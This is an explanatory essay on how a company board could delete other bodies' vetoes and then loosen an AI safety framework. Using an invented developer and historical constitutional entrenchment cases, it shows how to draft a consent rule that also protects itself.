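# How to stop a board from removing other bodies' vetoes before changing an AI safety policy

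## How a board can remove the vetoes first and change the policy second

A safety framework is a document that sets out which dangerous capabilities an AI developer will test its models for, and what the developer will do if it finds one. Most frameworks are based on thresholds. Under version 2 of OpenAI's framework, for example, a model crossed the "High" threshold for biological risk if it gave a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI promised not to release such a model until safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the research group that introduced the concept in 2023, lists twelve companies with a published framework, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Nine of the twelve set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development.

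Companies write these documents themselves and revise them often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, five of them from 2026, and OpenAI was rewriting its own in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Much of this revision is routine, because tests become outdated and new risks appear. But a revision can also loosen a framework by allowing something the earlier text ruled out or dropping something it required. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that one of its security standards had to keep out, according to the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

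Companies differ in who approves a revision, and outsiders can rarely do more than advise. Of the twelve clauses that METR collected, Magic's requires board approval with input from outside advisers. Under G42's, an internal governance board proposes changes and an executive committee approves them. Anthropic's has the board approve changes "in consultation with" a separate trust, and the company kept that wording in its July 2026 version. Six of the clauses name no approver, and none gives a veto to a body outside the company's management and board.

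The law does not supply a veto either. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the core of the state's frontier AI law SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but the section does not require anyone else's consent. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own risk practices and having government bodies check their claims. The approach has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

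A company that wants outsiders to rely on its AI safety policy can adopt a consent rule, which allows the policy to change only if two or more named bodies each agree. These consenting bodies might be the board, an independent trust and a safety committee. Each can block a change by withholding its agreement.

If the board can by itself repeal the rule requiring other bodies' consent to policy changes, it can do that first and then change the policy, perhaps at the same meeting. It never overrides a veto, because no veto is left when it votes on the policy. Whether the board can repeal the rule alone depends on how the rule ranks among the company's other rules.

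### Which company rules outrank which

A company acts mainly through its board of directors. Many US companies are incorporated in Delaware. Under section 141(a) of the Delaware General Corporation Law, the board manages the business or directs those who do, unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. Stockholders elect the directors but do not run the business from day to day.

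A company's rules form a ladder, and a rule on a lower rung gives way to a conflicting rule on a higher one:

1. The state's company statute, which only the legislature can change.
2. The charter, also called the certificate of incorporation, which the company files with the state. Amending it ordinarily takes a stockholder vote as well as the board's approval.
3. The bylaws, which deal with matters such as meetings, officers and voting procedure. Stockholders can amend them, and so can the board where the charter gives it that power, as charters often do.
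4. Board resolutions, which are formal decisions that the directors take by vote, and the policies that the board adopts by resolution. The board can change these alone.

Some companies also have more than one class of shares, each with different rights. In a class vote, the holders of one class vote separately, and their "no" can block a proposal that all the other holders support. When News Corporation asked its stockholders in 2004 to approve a move from Australia to Delaware, each class voted separately. The Murdoch family's shares formed their own class, so the public stockholders could have stopped the move.

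Trusts and contracts are separate from the ladder. A trust has its own governing document and trustees, and a company's board has no automatic say over either. A contract binds the company to another party, which may be able to enforce it even when the board would like to change course. By contrast, a board often sets up a safety committee by resolution and can dissolve it the same way.

Judging by their published approval clauses, most safety frameworks are on the lowest rung or come from executives below the board. The News Corporation case shows how far a promise on that rung can be relied on. Australian law required a stockholder vote before a company adopted a poison pill, a defence that makes a hostile takeover very expensive, while Delaware law let the board adopt one alone. A council of Australian pension investors therefore asked for a clause in the new charter. According to the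 investors' later complaint, the company's general counsel replied that there was too little time to draft one, and someone on the company's side proposed a board policy instead. Under this policy, any pill would lapse after a year unless the stockholders approved an extension, and the board would not avoid the vote by rolling the pill over.

The stockholders approved the move on 26 October 2004. On 8 November Liberty Media, another media group, emerged as a possible hostile bidder. The board adopted a poison pill and said it might or might not apply its policy, depending on the circumstances. A year later it extended the pill without a stockholder vote.

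The investors sued. In *UniSuper Ltd. v. News Corporation*, Chandler (2005), the head of Delaware's Court of Chancery, accepted the company's starting point that board policies are "typically revocable by the board at will", because a board that can adopt a policy must also be able to rescind it. He nevertheless let two of the five claims proceed. A board's contract to adopt a policy and keep it in place may be enforceable if others justifiably rely on that promise to their detriment. At that stage he had to take the investors' allegations as true, but he found it puzzling that such experienced investors had accepted a board policy, "a more transitory right than a charter provision". The parties later agreed to settle, as Morris James' *Court of Chancery Orders Parties to Modify Release Language in Settlement Agreement* (2006) reports, so the court never decided whether News Corporation had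 made such a contract. Likewise, if a trust or committee holds a veto only under a board policy, the board may revoke that veto unless the trust or committee can prove a contract behind the policy.

### Single and double entrenchment

The blog post *entrenching and undercutting*, which summarises an article by the legal scholar Barber, defines an entrenching rule as one that makes other rules harder to change than they would be under an institution's default rules for changing its law. The rules that become harder to change are entrenched. In a company whose board adopts policies by majority vote, that vote is the default. A consent rule is an entrenching rule, and it entrenches the risk limits in the safety framework.

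Under single entrenchment, a special procedure protects a provision, but the ordinary procedure is enough to change the special procedure itself. For example, the rule "the board may loosen the risk limits only with the consent of the trust and the safety committee" protects the risk limits but does not protect itself from repeal. Under double entrenchment, the special procedure also protects the provision that establishes it, so repealing the consent requirement takes the same consents as loosening the limits. In *Paradox of Self-Amendment*, the philosopher Peter Suber gives a bare model of a clause that covers itself: "Neither rule R nor this sentence shall be amended." His example forbids all amendment, whereas a consent rule would forbid only amendment without the named consents.

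The News Corporation negotiations produced one promise with double entrenchment and one without it. Rupert Murdoch signed agreements that limited the terms on which he could sell his voting shares to a large buyer. Nobody could amend or end those agreements without a vote of the other stockholders. This was double entrenchment because the vote requirement also protected itself. The board's policy on poison pills had no provision about its own repeal.

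A drafter who relies on implication to protect a consent rule from deletion leaves a later judge to decide whether the board can delete it. The argument for implied protection is that nobody would give a trust a veto that the board could cancel the next morning. This argument has some force where the surrounding text or the negotiations support it. Chandler drew a similar inference in the investors' favour when he read the promise not to roll over the pill as a possible promise not to rescind the policy, but he did so only to let the case continue, and the investors still had to prove it. A board that wants to delete the rule will argue that the text doesn't forbid deletion and that the board ordinarily has power over its own policies.

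### An invented company

Northmere is an invented AI developer, and its numbers serve only to make the arithmetic easy. Three bodies matter:

- The board has seven directors, and four votes carry a decision.
- An independent trust has five trustees, and three votes carry a decision.
- A safety committee has three members, and two votes carry a decision.

Nobody sits on more than one body, and absences do not lower the number of votes needed. The trustees choose their own successors under a trust agreement that the company cannot amend. The board appoints and removes the members of the safety committee. Northmere has a single class of shares, and its charter lets the board amend the bylaws.

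Northmere's safety framework contains a set of risk limits and a consent rule, which lets the company loosen the limits only if the board, the trust and the committee all agree. That takes at least nine votes, from four directors, three trustees and two committee members. This looks like a demanding safeguard to an outsider, because any four directors, any three trustees or any two committee members can stop a change by withholding their votes.

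But the board adopted the framework by resolution, and the consent rule is part of the framework. The rule requires consent to change the limits, but not to change the rule itself. Four directors can therefore pass one resolution that deletes the rule, and the same four can then pass another that loosens the limits. This reduces the number of people who must agree from nine to four, and the three trustees and two committee members whose consent the company had promised to seek never vote.

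California's publication duty would not prevent this. If the duty had applied to Northmere, the company would have had to publish the altered framework and a justification within 30 days. Having to explain itself in public may make a board reconsider, and the trustees could object loudly, but they could not stop the change. It is also hard to say that the board failed to comply with its framework, since nothing in the framework forbade the deletion, and by the later vote it no longer required consent.

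### Testing who can reach a policy change

Northmere's gap is easy to see because the company has few rules and the route has only two steps. Real companies have more documents, and a route may involve several of them. The test below, like Northmere, is an illustration, meant as a drafting aid and not as a legal doctrine.

1. List every provision that bears on the policy, and write beside each one who can change it.
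2. Mark every provision that the board can change alone.
3. Suppose that the board makes those changes in whatever way suits it best, and correct the list accordingly.
4. Mark anything that the board can now change alone and could not before. Go back to step 3, and stop when a round adds no new marks.
5. Look at the policy. If the board has reached the power to loosen it, the consent rule fails.
6. Repeat the whole exercise for each pair of bodies acting together.

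The list in step 1 has to cover more than the policy. It should include the consent rule, the rules for filling seats on each consenting body, and any power to decide what the key words mean. For instance, if the board alone decides whether a revision counts as "loosening", it can call a weaker limit a clarification and never ask for consent. The list should also include the charter and bylaws, since their provisions may override those in lower-ranking documents.

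For Northmere's board acting alone, the result is as follows.

| Provision | Who can change it at the start | When the board can change it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Consent rule | Board | Round 1 |
| Seats on the safety committee | Board | Round 1 |
| Bylaws | Board, or stockholders | Round 1 |
| Risk limits | Board, trust and committee together | Round 2 |
| Seats on the trust | Trustees | Never |
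| Charter | Board and stockholders together | Never |

At the start, the consent rule prevents the board from changing the risk limits alone. But the board can delete that rule in round 1, which changes the entry beside the risk limits from "board, trust and committee together" to "board". Round 2 therefore marks the limits as something the board can change alone, and the consent rule fails, though it would have passed a check of only the starting rules. A third round adds nothing, because the board still cannot change the trust's seats or the charter alone.

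Let *R*₁ be the set of provisions that a group can change at the outset, *R*₂ the set that it can change after making the changes open to it in *R*₁, and so on. The exercise ends when *R*ₙ₊₁ = *R*ₙ, which must happen eventually because the list is finite and every round except the last adds at least one provision. The method assumes that a group only gains powers, but some changes destroy them. For example, a board that abolished the safety committee while a rule still required the committee's consent might find that nobody could give it. When the test shows a failure, the drafter should therefore list the steps of the route in order and check that each one leaves the next one possible.

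The strength of the rule is then the number of people needed on the easiest lawful route, because people who want to loosen a policy can choose that route. We count the smallest group of people whose votes can carry every step of a route, and take the lowest count across all routes. The same four directors can delete Northmere's rule and then loosen the limits, so that route counts as four, not eight. The direct route needs nine people, so the strength of the rule is min(9, 4) = 4.

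A company that adds vetoes to show it is serious may therefore not make its rule any stronger. Suppose Northmere required all five trustees to agree instead of three. The direct route would then need eleven people, but the rule's strength would still be four. Requiring a fourth body's consent would not raise it either. The strength increases only if the weakest route changes.

The headcount is a rough measure. Four directors who owe their seats to one investor may be easier to win over than two independent committee members, and a step that takes months gives opponents time to organise. The test also covers only lawful routes. If the board acts without a power it needs, the other bodies may have a claim in court, which is a slower kind of protection.

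Testing pairs of bodies adds little while the board can succeed alone, because any pair that includes the board also succeeds, and the trust and committee together cannot revise a policy that belongs to the board. Pairs start to matter once the company has stopped the board from succeeding alone. Suppose that Northmere moves the consent rule into a document that the board cannot change alone, and adds a sentence that requires the same three consents for any change to the rule itself. Suppose also that the courts enforce that sentence as written, but the board still appoints the safety committee.

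| Who acts | Whose consent is still missing | Can they loosen the limits? |
|---|---|---|
| Board alone | Trust | No |
| Board and committee | Trust | No |
| Trust and committee | Board | No |
| Board and trust | Nobody's, once the board has replaced two committee members | Yes |

Acting alone, the board can now secure only the committee's consent. It can replace two committee members with people who will vote its way, but it still needs the trust's consent and cannot fill the trust's seats. If the trust agrees with the board, however, the committee cannot block the change. Four directors and three trustees are enough to decide the matter, because the two new committee members supply the remaining votes. Northmere would still be telling the public that three bodies must agree, when in practice two are enough.

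## Writing a consent rule that also protects itself

Legislatures have been making two-step changes since at least the 1850s, and courts have ruled on several of them. The outcomes have often depended on a few words, such as those saying whether the special procedure also applied to its own repeal. None of these rulings binds a court interpreting a company's rules, and boards differ from parliaments. But the cases show drafters how people get around a protective rule once they have the votes, and which words the rule was missing.

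### New South Wales: a rule that covered its own repeal

New South Wales's 1855 constitution required special majorities in the colony's legislature to alter its upper house, the Legislative Council. The requirement did not cover its own repeal, and the legislature repealed it without special majorities in 1857. Queensland's constitution required a two-thirds majority in the upper house for any change to that house, but this requirement did not cover its own repeal either, and the state's parliament repealed it in 1908. Judges of the High Court of Australia recalled both episodes in *Attorney-General for the State of New South Wales v Trethowan* (1931), a case about a better-drafted rule.

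The New South Wales parliament had added that rule, section 7A, to the state's Constitution Act in 1929. It applied to any bill that would abolish the Legislative Council or alter its constitution or powers. Nobody could present such a bill to the Governor for royal assent, the last step in making a law, until a majority of those voting in a referendum had approved it. Subsection 6 extended the same procedure to "any Bill for the repeal or amendment of this section", an arrangement called double entrenchment.

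A new parliament tried a two-step change at the end of 1930. One bill would repeal section 7A and another would abolish the Council. Both bills were introduced in the Council, and both houses passed them without a referendum. One of the judges, Rich, thought that the Council's members had apparently relied on the belief that the bills could not become law until the voters approved them. If that belief had been wrong, their votes would have abolished the Council.

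Two members of the Council sued to stop the bills from reaching the Governor. They won by four judges to one in the state's Supreme Court and by three to two in the High Court. The government appealed to the Privy Council in London, then the final court of appeal for the Australian states, and lost again in *Attorney-General for New South Wales v Trethowan* (1932).

The government mainly argued that a parliament cannot bind its successors. Its lawyer objected only to subsection 6, which protected section 7A from repeal. He accepted that the section would have been valid without it, since a later parliament could then have removed the section at any time. The High Court judges accepted that the British Parliament could not bind itself in this way, but the New South Wales legislature was in a different position because it got its powers from British statutes.

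The most important of these was the Colonial Laws Validity Act 1865. Section 5 gave the legislature full power to make laws about its own constitution, powers and procedure, provided that it passed them in the "manner and form" required by the law in force at the time. The Privy Council's reasoning had three steps:

1. The legislature had the power to enact section 7A, because it was a law about the legislature's own powers.
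2. A bill to repeal section 7A was also a law about those powers, so the legislature had to pass it in the required manner and form.
3. Section 7A was still in force and required a referendum, so the repeal needed one too.

The Privy Council added that a repeal without a referendum would not be a valid Act even if the Governor assented to it. It also refused to treat a bill that repeals a law differently from a bill that makes one.

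Dixon, one of the High Court majority, explained why the words about manner and form were essential. A legislature that keeps full power over its own powers can always lift a restriction it has placed on itself, either by formally repealing it or by passing a later law that is inconsistent with it. The restriction held in New South Wales because a higher statute required the legislature to follow its own procedural rules for as long as they were in force.

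The two dissenting judges of the High Court of Australia made points that a company's lawyers could adapt. Chief Justice Gavan Duffy thought the authority that had introduced the referendum could also remove it. He added that "manner and form" could cover only steps taken by the legislature itself, not approval by outsiders. A board might likewise argue that a rule about how it passes resolutions cannot give a veto to an independent trust. McTiernan pointed out that the colony's legislature could have repealed the special-majority requirements of 1855 even if the constitution had required a special majority to do so. The British statute that brought that constitution into force let the new legislature repeal such conditions like any other law.

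A consent rule therefore needs an express statement that it covers its own repeal and amendment, and support from something the board cannot change alone. Section 7A has two other useful details. It protected the Council's constitution and powers as well as its existence, so parliament could not keep the Council but make it powerless. It also listed by number eight sections of the Constitution Act that parliament could still change without a referendum, which left less room for argument about where the protection ended.

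### Ireland: a temporary power that extended itself

Article 50 of the Irish Free State's 1922 constitution let the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, amend the constitution by ordinary legislation for the first eight years. After that period, which was due to end in December 1930, an amendment would also need approval in a referendum.

In May 1929 parliament passed the *Constitution (Amendment No. 16) Act, 1929*. Its one operative section replaced "eight years" with "sixteen years" throughout Article 50. The Act's long title stated that its purpose was to extend the time for amendments without a referendum. Parliament was still within the original eight years, so it passed the Act without a referendum, and it went on amending the constitution by ordinary legislation after 1930.

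One of those later amendments, in 1931, set up a tribunal of military officers to try political offences. Prisoners awaiting trial before it challenged their detention in *State (Ryan) v Lennon*. If parliament had lacked the power to extend the eight years, the 1931 amendment was void, because the people had never voted on it.

The Supreme Court rejected the challenge in December 1934 by two judges to one. The majority reasoned that Article 50 gave parliament the power to amend the constitution, and that this power covered Article 50 itself because it was part of the constitution and its drafters had not exempted it, though they could have.

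Chief Justice Kennedy dissented. *Free State Constitution* (Waikato Times, 1934) reported his conclusion that every amendment since 1930 was void because parliament had never submitted it to the people. This would have undone the removal of the oath of allegiance to the King and the abolition of appeals to the Privy Council. In his view, parliament had received a power for a limited time and could not use it to extend that time.

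The judges disagreed about what kind of thing the time limit was. The majority treated it as part of the text that parliament could amend, while Kennedy treated it as a limit on the power to amend. His reading fits the purpose of the limit better. If parliament could change eight years to sixteen, it could later change sixteen to a hundred, and the people might never get their vote. The majority's reading fits the words better, and the majority won. (The logical side of the dispute, whether a rule can authorise its own amendment at all, is known as Ross's paradox.)

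Ireland's next constitution, adopted in 1937, closed this gap. It again let parliament make amendments without a referendum for a starting period, this time of three years. But Article 51, which gave parliament this power, did not let parliament use it to amend Article 51 itself or Article 46, which contained the permanent amendment procedure.

A company could easily repeat the mistake of 1922. Suppose Northmere, the invented AI developer, expects its framework to need many early corrections, so it lets the board revise the whole document alone for two years before the consent rule takes effect. In month 23, four directors could change "two years" to "twenty years". A temporary power to revise must therefore expressly exclude its own end date and the rule that will replace it. The Irish amendment also shows why a consent rule has to cover amendment as well as repeal, since parliament postponed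 the referendum by changing one number.

### Hungary and the United Kingdom: leaving the protection to implication

No court in Hungary heard the argument that a rule implicitly protects itself, and judges in the United Kingdom disagreed about it.

Hungary's old constitution allowed two-thirds of the members of parliament to amend or replace it. The governing coalition held that many seats between 1994 and 1998, but it added a stricter requirement to show that it would cooperate with the opposition. Under Article 24(5), four-fifths of the members had to approve the detailed rules for preparing a new constitution. This gave the opposition a say in how the drafting would proceed, although the final vote on the constitution still needed only two-thirds.

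In April 2010 Fidesz and its ally, the Christian Democratic People's Party, won 263 of the 386 seats in parliament. That was more than the two-thirds (258) they needed to amend the constitution alone, but 46 short of the four-fifths (309) that Article 24(5) required. *Hungary's Constitutional Transformation* (Kovács and Tóth, 2011) records that on 5 July parliament repealed Article 24(5) by an amendment that needed only two-thirds. Hungary had a new constitution by the following April, and the opposition had boycotted the process.

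The political theorist Andrew Arato argued that the repeal was unlawful. In *Arato on Constitution Making in Hungary and the 4/5 Rule* (2011), he conceded that Article 24(5) did not refer to itself. But he thought it was best read as protecting itself by implication, because otherwise a two-thirds majority could avoid the four-fifths requirement by deleting it. He compared it with the clause of Germany's constitution that puts some principles beyond amendment, and with the US Constitution's protection of the states' equal votes in the Senate. Neither clause mentions itself, but lawyers treat both as protected.

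Nobody tested the argument in court. Hungary's Constitutional Court had held that it had no power to review constitutional amendments, and Arato thought this was the main reason the opposition did not bring a case. The comparison with Germany and the United States also helps a drafter only a little, because a shared understanding among lawyers protects a clause only while people with power accept it. One more sentence in Article 24(5) would have made the repeal plainly unlawful, but a court would still have had to be willing to hear the case.

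Arato noticed a second drafting error in the same article. The parliament that adopted it had meant it to expire, but the expiry date was only in the accompanying legislation, not in the constitution. Fidesz repealed the article, which avoided any dispute about whether it was still in force. A consent rule meant to end on a certain date should therefore include that date in its own text.

Fidesz left the two-thirds threshold in place, and in April 2026 another party, TISZA, won a two-thirds majority. TISZA could easily adopt a new constitution alone, according to *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments* (Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek, 2026), though the government has promised broad consultation and a referendum. In July it used its majority to remove the president at once and to end the terms of four constitutional judges. Whoever next has the votes can use a gap in an amendment rule,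 so directors who leave a gap in a consent rule because they trust each other may not be on the board when somebody uses it.

In Britain, the Parliament Act 1911 took away the House of Lords' power to block most legislation. If the House of Commons passed a bill in three successive sessions, over at least two years, the bill could become law without the Lords' consent. But the Lords kept their veto over any bill to extend the life of a parliament beyond five years, so a Commons majority could not postpone an election by itself.

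In 1949 the Commons used the 1911 procedure to amend the 1911 Act without the Lords' consent, cutting the required sessions from three to two and the delay from two years to one. Legal scholars then argued for decades about whether this was valid. *The Parliament Act 1949* (House of Lords Library, 2005) sets out both positions. William Wade, Owen Hood Phillips and Graham Zellick held that the Commons and the monarch were delegates with a limited lawmaking power, and that a delegate cannot enlarge its own power. Stanley de Smith and Rodney Brazier held that Parliament had redefined itself for particular purposes, so a law made under the 1911 procedure was as valid as any other.

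The dispute reached the courts when the Commons used the shortened procedure to ban hunting with dogs. In *R (Jackson) v Attorney General* (2005), nine Law Lords, then the judges of the country's highest court, upheld the 1949 Act and the hunting ban. This made a two-step change easier to imagine. If the Commons could use the 1911 procedure to amend the 1911 Act, it might first delete the exception for bills extending a parliament's life and then extend its own life, both without the Lords' consent.

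Lord Bingham thought the Commons could do this. He had accepted that a law made under the 1911 procedure was a full Act of Parliament, and he found nothing in the wording that stopped such an Act from changing the exception. He also doubted that the Parliament of 1911 had meant to leave a government with no way out of a deadlock except to create enough new peers to win the vote.

Lord Nicholls took the opposite view. He reasoned that because the 1911 Act excluded bills that extend a parliament's life, it also excluded, by implication, reaching the same result in two steps. Otherwise the Commons could easily get around the Act's express exclusion. Most of the judges agreed with him, but none had to decide the question, because the hunting ban did not extend the life of a parliament.

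*The definition of Parliament after Jackson*, an article on the judgment, argues that the logic of the decision supports the two-step route and that the majority did not fully explain why it resisted that route. This criticism has some force, because a court that accepts that a procedure can be used to rewrite the Act that created it needs a reason to treat one phrase of that Act differently. Lord Nicholls's reason, that the exception would otherwise be easy to defeat, is the same one Arato gave for the four-fifths rule, and it did not persuade Bingham.

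In December 2000 Lord Donaldson, a retired senior judge, introduced a bill under which only an Act passed by both Houses in the ordinary way could amend the Parliament Acts. He warned in the explanatory notes that the Commons could otherwise use the Parliament Acts procedure as a first step towards extending its own life. The bill never became law, and without it nine of the country's most senior judges could not agree on whether the Commons could do this. A company that leaves the same point open in its consent rule should expect its lawyers to disagree too, and the board will be able to choose which lawyer's advice to follow.

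### New Zealand: an unprotected rule that has lasted

Section 268 of New Zealand's Electoral Act 1993 still works even though it doesn't protect itself. It requires the support of either 75 per cent of all members of Parliament or a majority in a referendum to change the most important parts of the electoral system, including the length of a parliament's term, the drawing of electoral districts, the voting age and the method of voting. But section 268 is not on its own list of protected provisions, so a simple majority in Parliament could amend or repeal it, as a note in *New Zealand Constitution 2000* (2022) points out.

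A New Zealand government is unlikely to repeal section 268 to lengthen its own term, because it would have to do so in public and everyone would know why. Members of Parliament also passed the original version of the rule unanimously in 1956, and were unanimous again in 1993, so no large party can call it a trick by its opponents. A lawyer made this point to the Supreme Court, according to a hearing transcript from the Courts of New Zealand, and added that single entrenchment still makes Parliament directly confront what it is doing.

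The 75 per cent rule also fits New Zealand's tradition of confirming fundamental electoral changes by referendum, which its chief electoral officer described to Canadian legislators in July 2016 (openparliament.ca, 2016). Self-interest probably helps protect the rule too, because governments in New Zealand expect to be in opposition one day, and a party that deletes the rule also frees its rivals from it.

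Without such broad agreement, entrenchment can be short-lived. In November 2022 the Green Party proposed requiring a 60 per cent majority to change a provision against privatising water services. Oakley's *Does Content Count?* describes how Parliament accepted this under urgency, a procedure for passing bills quickly, and soon removed it because of heavy criticism.

The second weakness of section 268 is its narrow scope. In 2010 Parliament barred all serving prisoners from enrolling to vote, without a 75 per cent majority. Prisoners argued in *Ngaronoa v Attorney-General* that this had changed a protected provision. *Tracking the Pendulum Swing on Legislative Entrenchment in New Zealand* explains that in 2018 the Supreme Court had to decide first whether section 268 applied, and only then whether a breach would make the law invalid. The majority held that the section protected the minimum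 voting age but not other limits on who could vote. Parliament could therefore narrow the electorate through a neighbouring provision, and the court did not need to decide the effect of a breach.

Northmere's board has few of New Zealand politicians' reasons for restraint. It meets in private, no opposition party is waiting to replace it, and the directors who would benefit from deleting the consent rule need not fear that a rival board will use the same freedom against them. Single entrenchment may still be better than nothing, since it forces directors to take an extra, embarrassing step, but a company that promises other bodies a veto should not rely on embarrassment to preserve it.

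### A model clause for Northmere

Here is a first version of a stronger consent rule for Northmere. It assumes that the risk limits are in sections 3 to 6 of the framework.

> **Changes that need three consents**
>
> 1. A protected change is void unless the Board, the Trust and the Safety Committee have each approved its exact text in writing beforehand.
>
> 2. A protected change is anything that would, in one step or several:
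>    (a) loosen a risk limit;
>    (b) repeal, amend, suspend, waive or replace any part of this clause; or
>    (c) change the meaning of a term used in this clause or in a risk limit.
>
> 3. The risk limits are sections 3 to 6 of this framework, including the tests they prescribe. To loosen a risk limit is to allow anything it forbids, or to drop, weaken or delay anything it requires. This applies whether the method is repeal, amendment, suspension, waiver, replacement or a new interpretation.
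>
> 4. Any change to the text of a risk limit counts as loosening it unless the Board, the Trust and the Safety Committee all agree in writing that it does not.
>
> 5. No other power to change this framework, permanent or temporary, covers a protected change.

Paragraph 2(b) provides the double entrenchment. Each of its verbs blocks a different move by four directors, as does the rule on definitions in 2(c).

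| Words in the clause | What four directors could try without them |
|---|---|
| Repeal | Delete the clause, then loosen the limits |
| Amend | Keep the clause but let any one of the three bodies give consent for all |
| Suspend | Switch the clause off for 90 days and release a model in that time |
| Waive | Leave the clause in force but excuse one model from it |
| Replace | Adopt a new framework that has no such clause and let the old one lapse |
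| Change the meaning | Define "Safety Committee" as the chief executive's own staff |

Some of these words overlap. A court might well decide that "amend" includes "repeal", and the Privy Council saw no useful difference between a repealing bill and any other. It is still worth listing them all so that the trust doesn't have to win that argument.

The words **suspend** and **waive** matter more in a company than in a parliament. Section 7A of the New South Wales constitution covered only bills for repeal or amendment, which was enough because parliament would normally need another bill to suspend a law. A board can suspend a policy with a short resolution, and an executive may grant an exemption by email. Paragraph 2 therefore covers "anything that would" have the listed effects, not only formal resolutions.

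**Replace** is included because companies often revise their frameworks by publishing a complete new version instead of editing single sentences. Without this word, directors could say they had never changed the consent rule in version 3 and had simply adopted version 4.

**Change the meaning** covers edits to text outside the consent rule that alter what the rule does. If sections 3 to 6 forbid the release of a model that gives "meaningful help" with a biological weapon, the board could leave those sections untouched and define "meaningful" elsewhere so that hardly any model qualifies. It could also renumber the framework so that sections 3 to 6 contain the contact details and the publication schedule. In both cases, the wording of the consent rule would stay the same, but the board could change the limits it was written to protect without the other bodies' consent.

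The other phrases come mostly from the cases. **Void** follows the Privy Council's view that a repeal without the required referendum would not be a valid Act. If the clause said only that the board "must seek" consent, the directors could argue that they had broken a promise but that the change still took effect. **In one step or several** makes explicit what Lord Nicholls had to find by implication. It also helps against a series of small changes that each look harmless.

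**Each** means that one body's approval cannot replace another's, and that a joint meeting cannot outvote the trustees. **Exact text** stops the board from getting approval for a general idea and filling in the details later. **Beforehand** stops it from releasing a model before getting approval. These words cannot make a body take its own vote seriously. The trustees could still approve a bad change because they expect the safety committee to reject it, much as the members of the Legislative Council seem to have relied on the voters. If the committee also approves it, nobody is left to stop it.

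Paragraph 3 defines loosening by its effect. Including the tests stops the board from keeping a strict limit but replacing its test with one that rarely detects a problem. Naming the protected sections by number, as the New South Wales drafters did for their exceptions, shows readers what the clause covers. But an important limit in section 7 would have no protection, which is the risk *Ngaronoa* illustrates. Before adopting the clause, Northmere should check whether any rule outside sections 3 to 6 could make those sections pointless.

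Paragraph 4 stops the board from deciding alone what counts as loosening. The drawback is that even a better test or a spelling correction in sections 3 to 6 needs three signatures. One stubborn body could also refuse to admit that a stricter limit is stricter. The board can get around this by adding the stricter limit to another section and leaving the old text alone. Routine corrections could go to all three bodies in one batch every few months.

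Paragraph 5 addresses the Irish case. Even if another section lets the board "revise this framework at any time", or revise everything during the first two years, that power does not cover the protected changes. The directors cannot use a temporary power to extend its own duration in a way that weakens the clause.

If a court enforces the clause as written, four directors can no longer delete the consent rule and then loosen the limits. On the headcount used earlier, loosening them now takes seven people instead of four. It doesn't take nine because the board still controls the safety committee's seats. South Africa's government used control over seats to get around a voting rule in the 1950s, when it enlarged the Senate to obtain a majority it lacked. The clause also leaves open what happens to the framework if Northmere merges with another company or converts into a different kind of company.

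The wording of a consent rule cannot settle whether a court will enforce it. In New South Wales, section 7A could bind the parliament because a higher law, the Colonial Laws Validity Act, required the parliament to follow it. Northmere's clause is part of a policy that the board adopted by resolution, and so far no higher rule requires the board to obey it.

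## Can a rule control its own amendment? Ross's paradox and the replies

Northmere's model clause covers changes to "any part of this clause", so the three bodies must follow the clause to change it. The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross argued that a supreme amendment rule cannot control its own amendment. If his argument also applied to companies, double entrenchment would rest on a logical mistake that better wording would not fix.

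Ross set out the argument in "On Self-Reference and a Puzzle in Constitutional Law", published in the journal *Mind* in 1969. (Logicians also use the name "Ross's paradox" for an unrelated puzzle, in which an order to post a letter seems to imply an order to post it or burn it.)

### Ross's argument

Ross's example was section 88 of the Danish constitution, which sets a slow procedure for amending it. Parliament passes a bill, a general election follows, and the new parliament must pass the bill again unchanged. The bill then goes to a referendum, where it needs a majority of those voting and the support of at least 40 per cent of the electorate. Finally, the monarch assents.

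Suppose the Danes find this too demanding. They follow every step of section 88 to adopt a new section 88, under which a two-thirds vote in parliament is enough. Most lawyers would call the new section valid. Ratti (2019), in *Three Kinds of Logical Indeterminacy in the Law*, sets out the reasoning that Ross found behind this view, which in the Danish case runs as follows:

1. The constitution may be amended by the old procedure, and only by the old procedure.
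2. The Danes have used the old procedure to adopt a rule that the constitution may be amended by a two-thirds vote, and only by a two-thirds vote.
3. Therefore the constitution may be amended by a two-thirds vote, and only by a two-thirds vote.

Line 3 contradicts line 1, and no sound deduction can contradict one of its premises. The contradiction depends on the word "only", because without it the constitution could have two amendment procedures. Ross assumed that a new law gets its validity by deduction from the rule that authorised it. On that assumption, the new section 88 cannot get its validity from the old one.

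Ross's contradiction claim is separate from his claim that a rule is meaningless to the extent that it refers to itself. To find out what "this sentence" means, we have to replace those words with the whole sentence, but the whole sentence contains them too, so the process never ends. Ross thought the same problem arose with partial self-reference. If section 88 applies to all 89 sections of the constitution, he would accept that it has a meaning for the other 88 but deny that it has any for its own amendment.

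Ross thought Denmark could still replace section 88, and he proposed an unwritten rule above it to explain how. Under this rule, people must obey the authority that section 88 sets up until that authority names a successor, then obey the successor until it names another, and so on indefinitely. Once the old authority has named a successor, it follows from the unwritten rule that people must obey the successor. This conclusion is consistent with the rule it was deduced from, and section 88 no longer has to refer to itself.

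Suber objects that Ross's remedy makes the supreme rule of change immutable. Ross began with a written rule that the Danes apparently could change, but his remedy relies on an unwritten rule that nobody enacted or can amend.

### The replies of Hart, Raz and Suber

H. L. A. Hart, an Oxford legal philosopher, answered an earlier version of Ross's argument in "Self-Referring Laws" (1964), insisting that a rule of change can provide for its own amendment. An ordinary sentence such as "Every sentence in this document is in English" supports him, because it covers itself and a reader can check it without falling into a regress. According to Ratti, philosophers now reject Ross's claim about meaning almost entirely, partly because some self-referring statements are plainly sound and partly because similar paradoxes can arise among statements that do not refer to themselves.

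A drafter who still worried about self-reference could write two clauses, each requiring the three consents for any change to the other. Together they would give the same protection without either clause mentioning itself.

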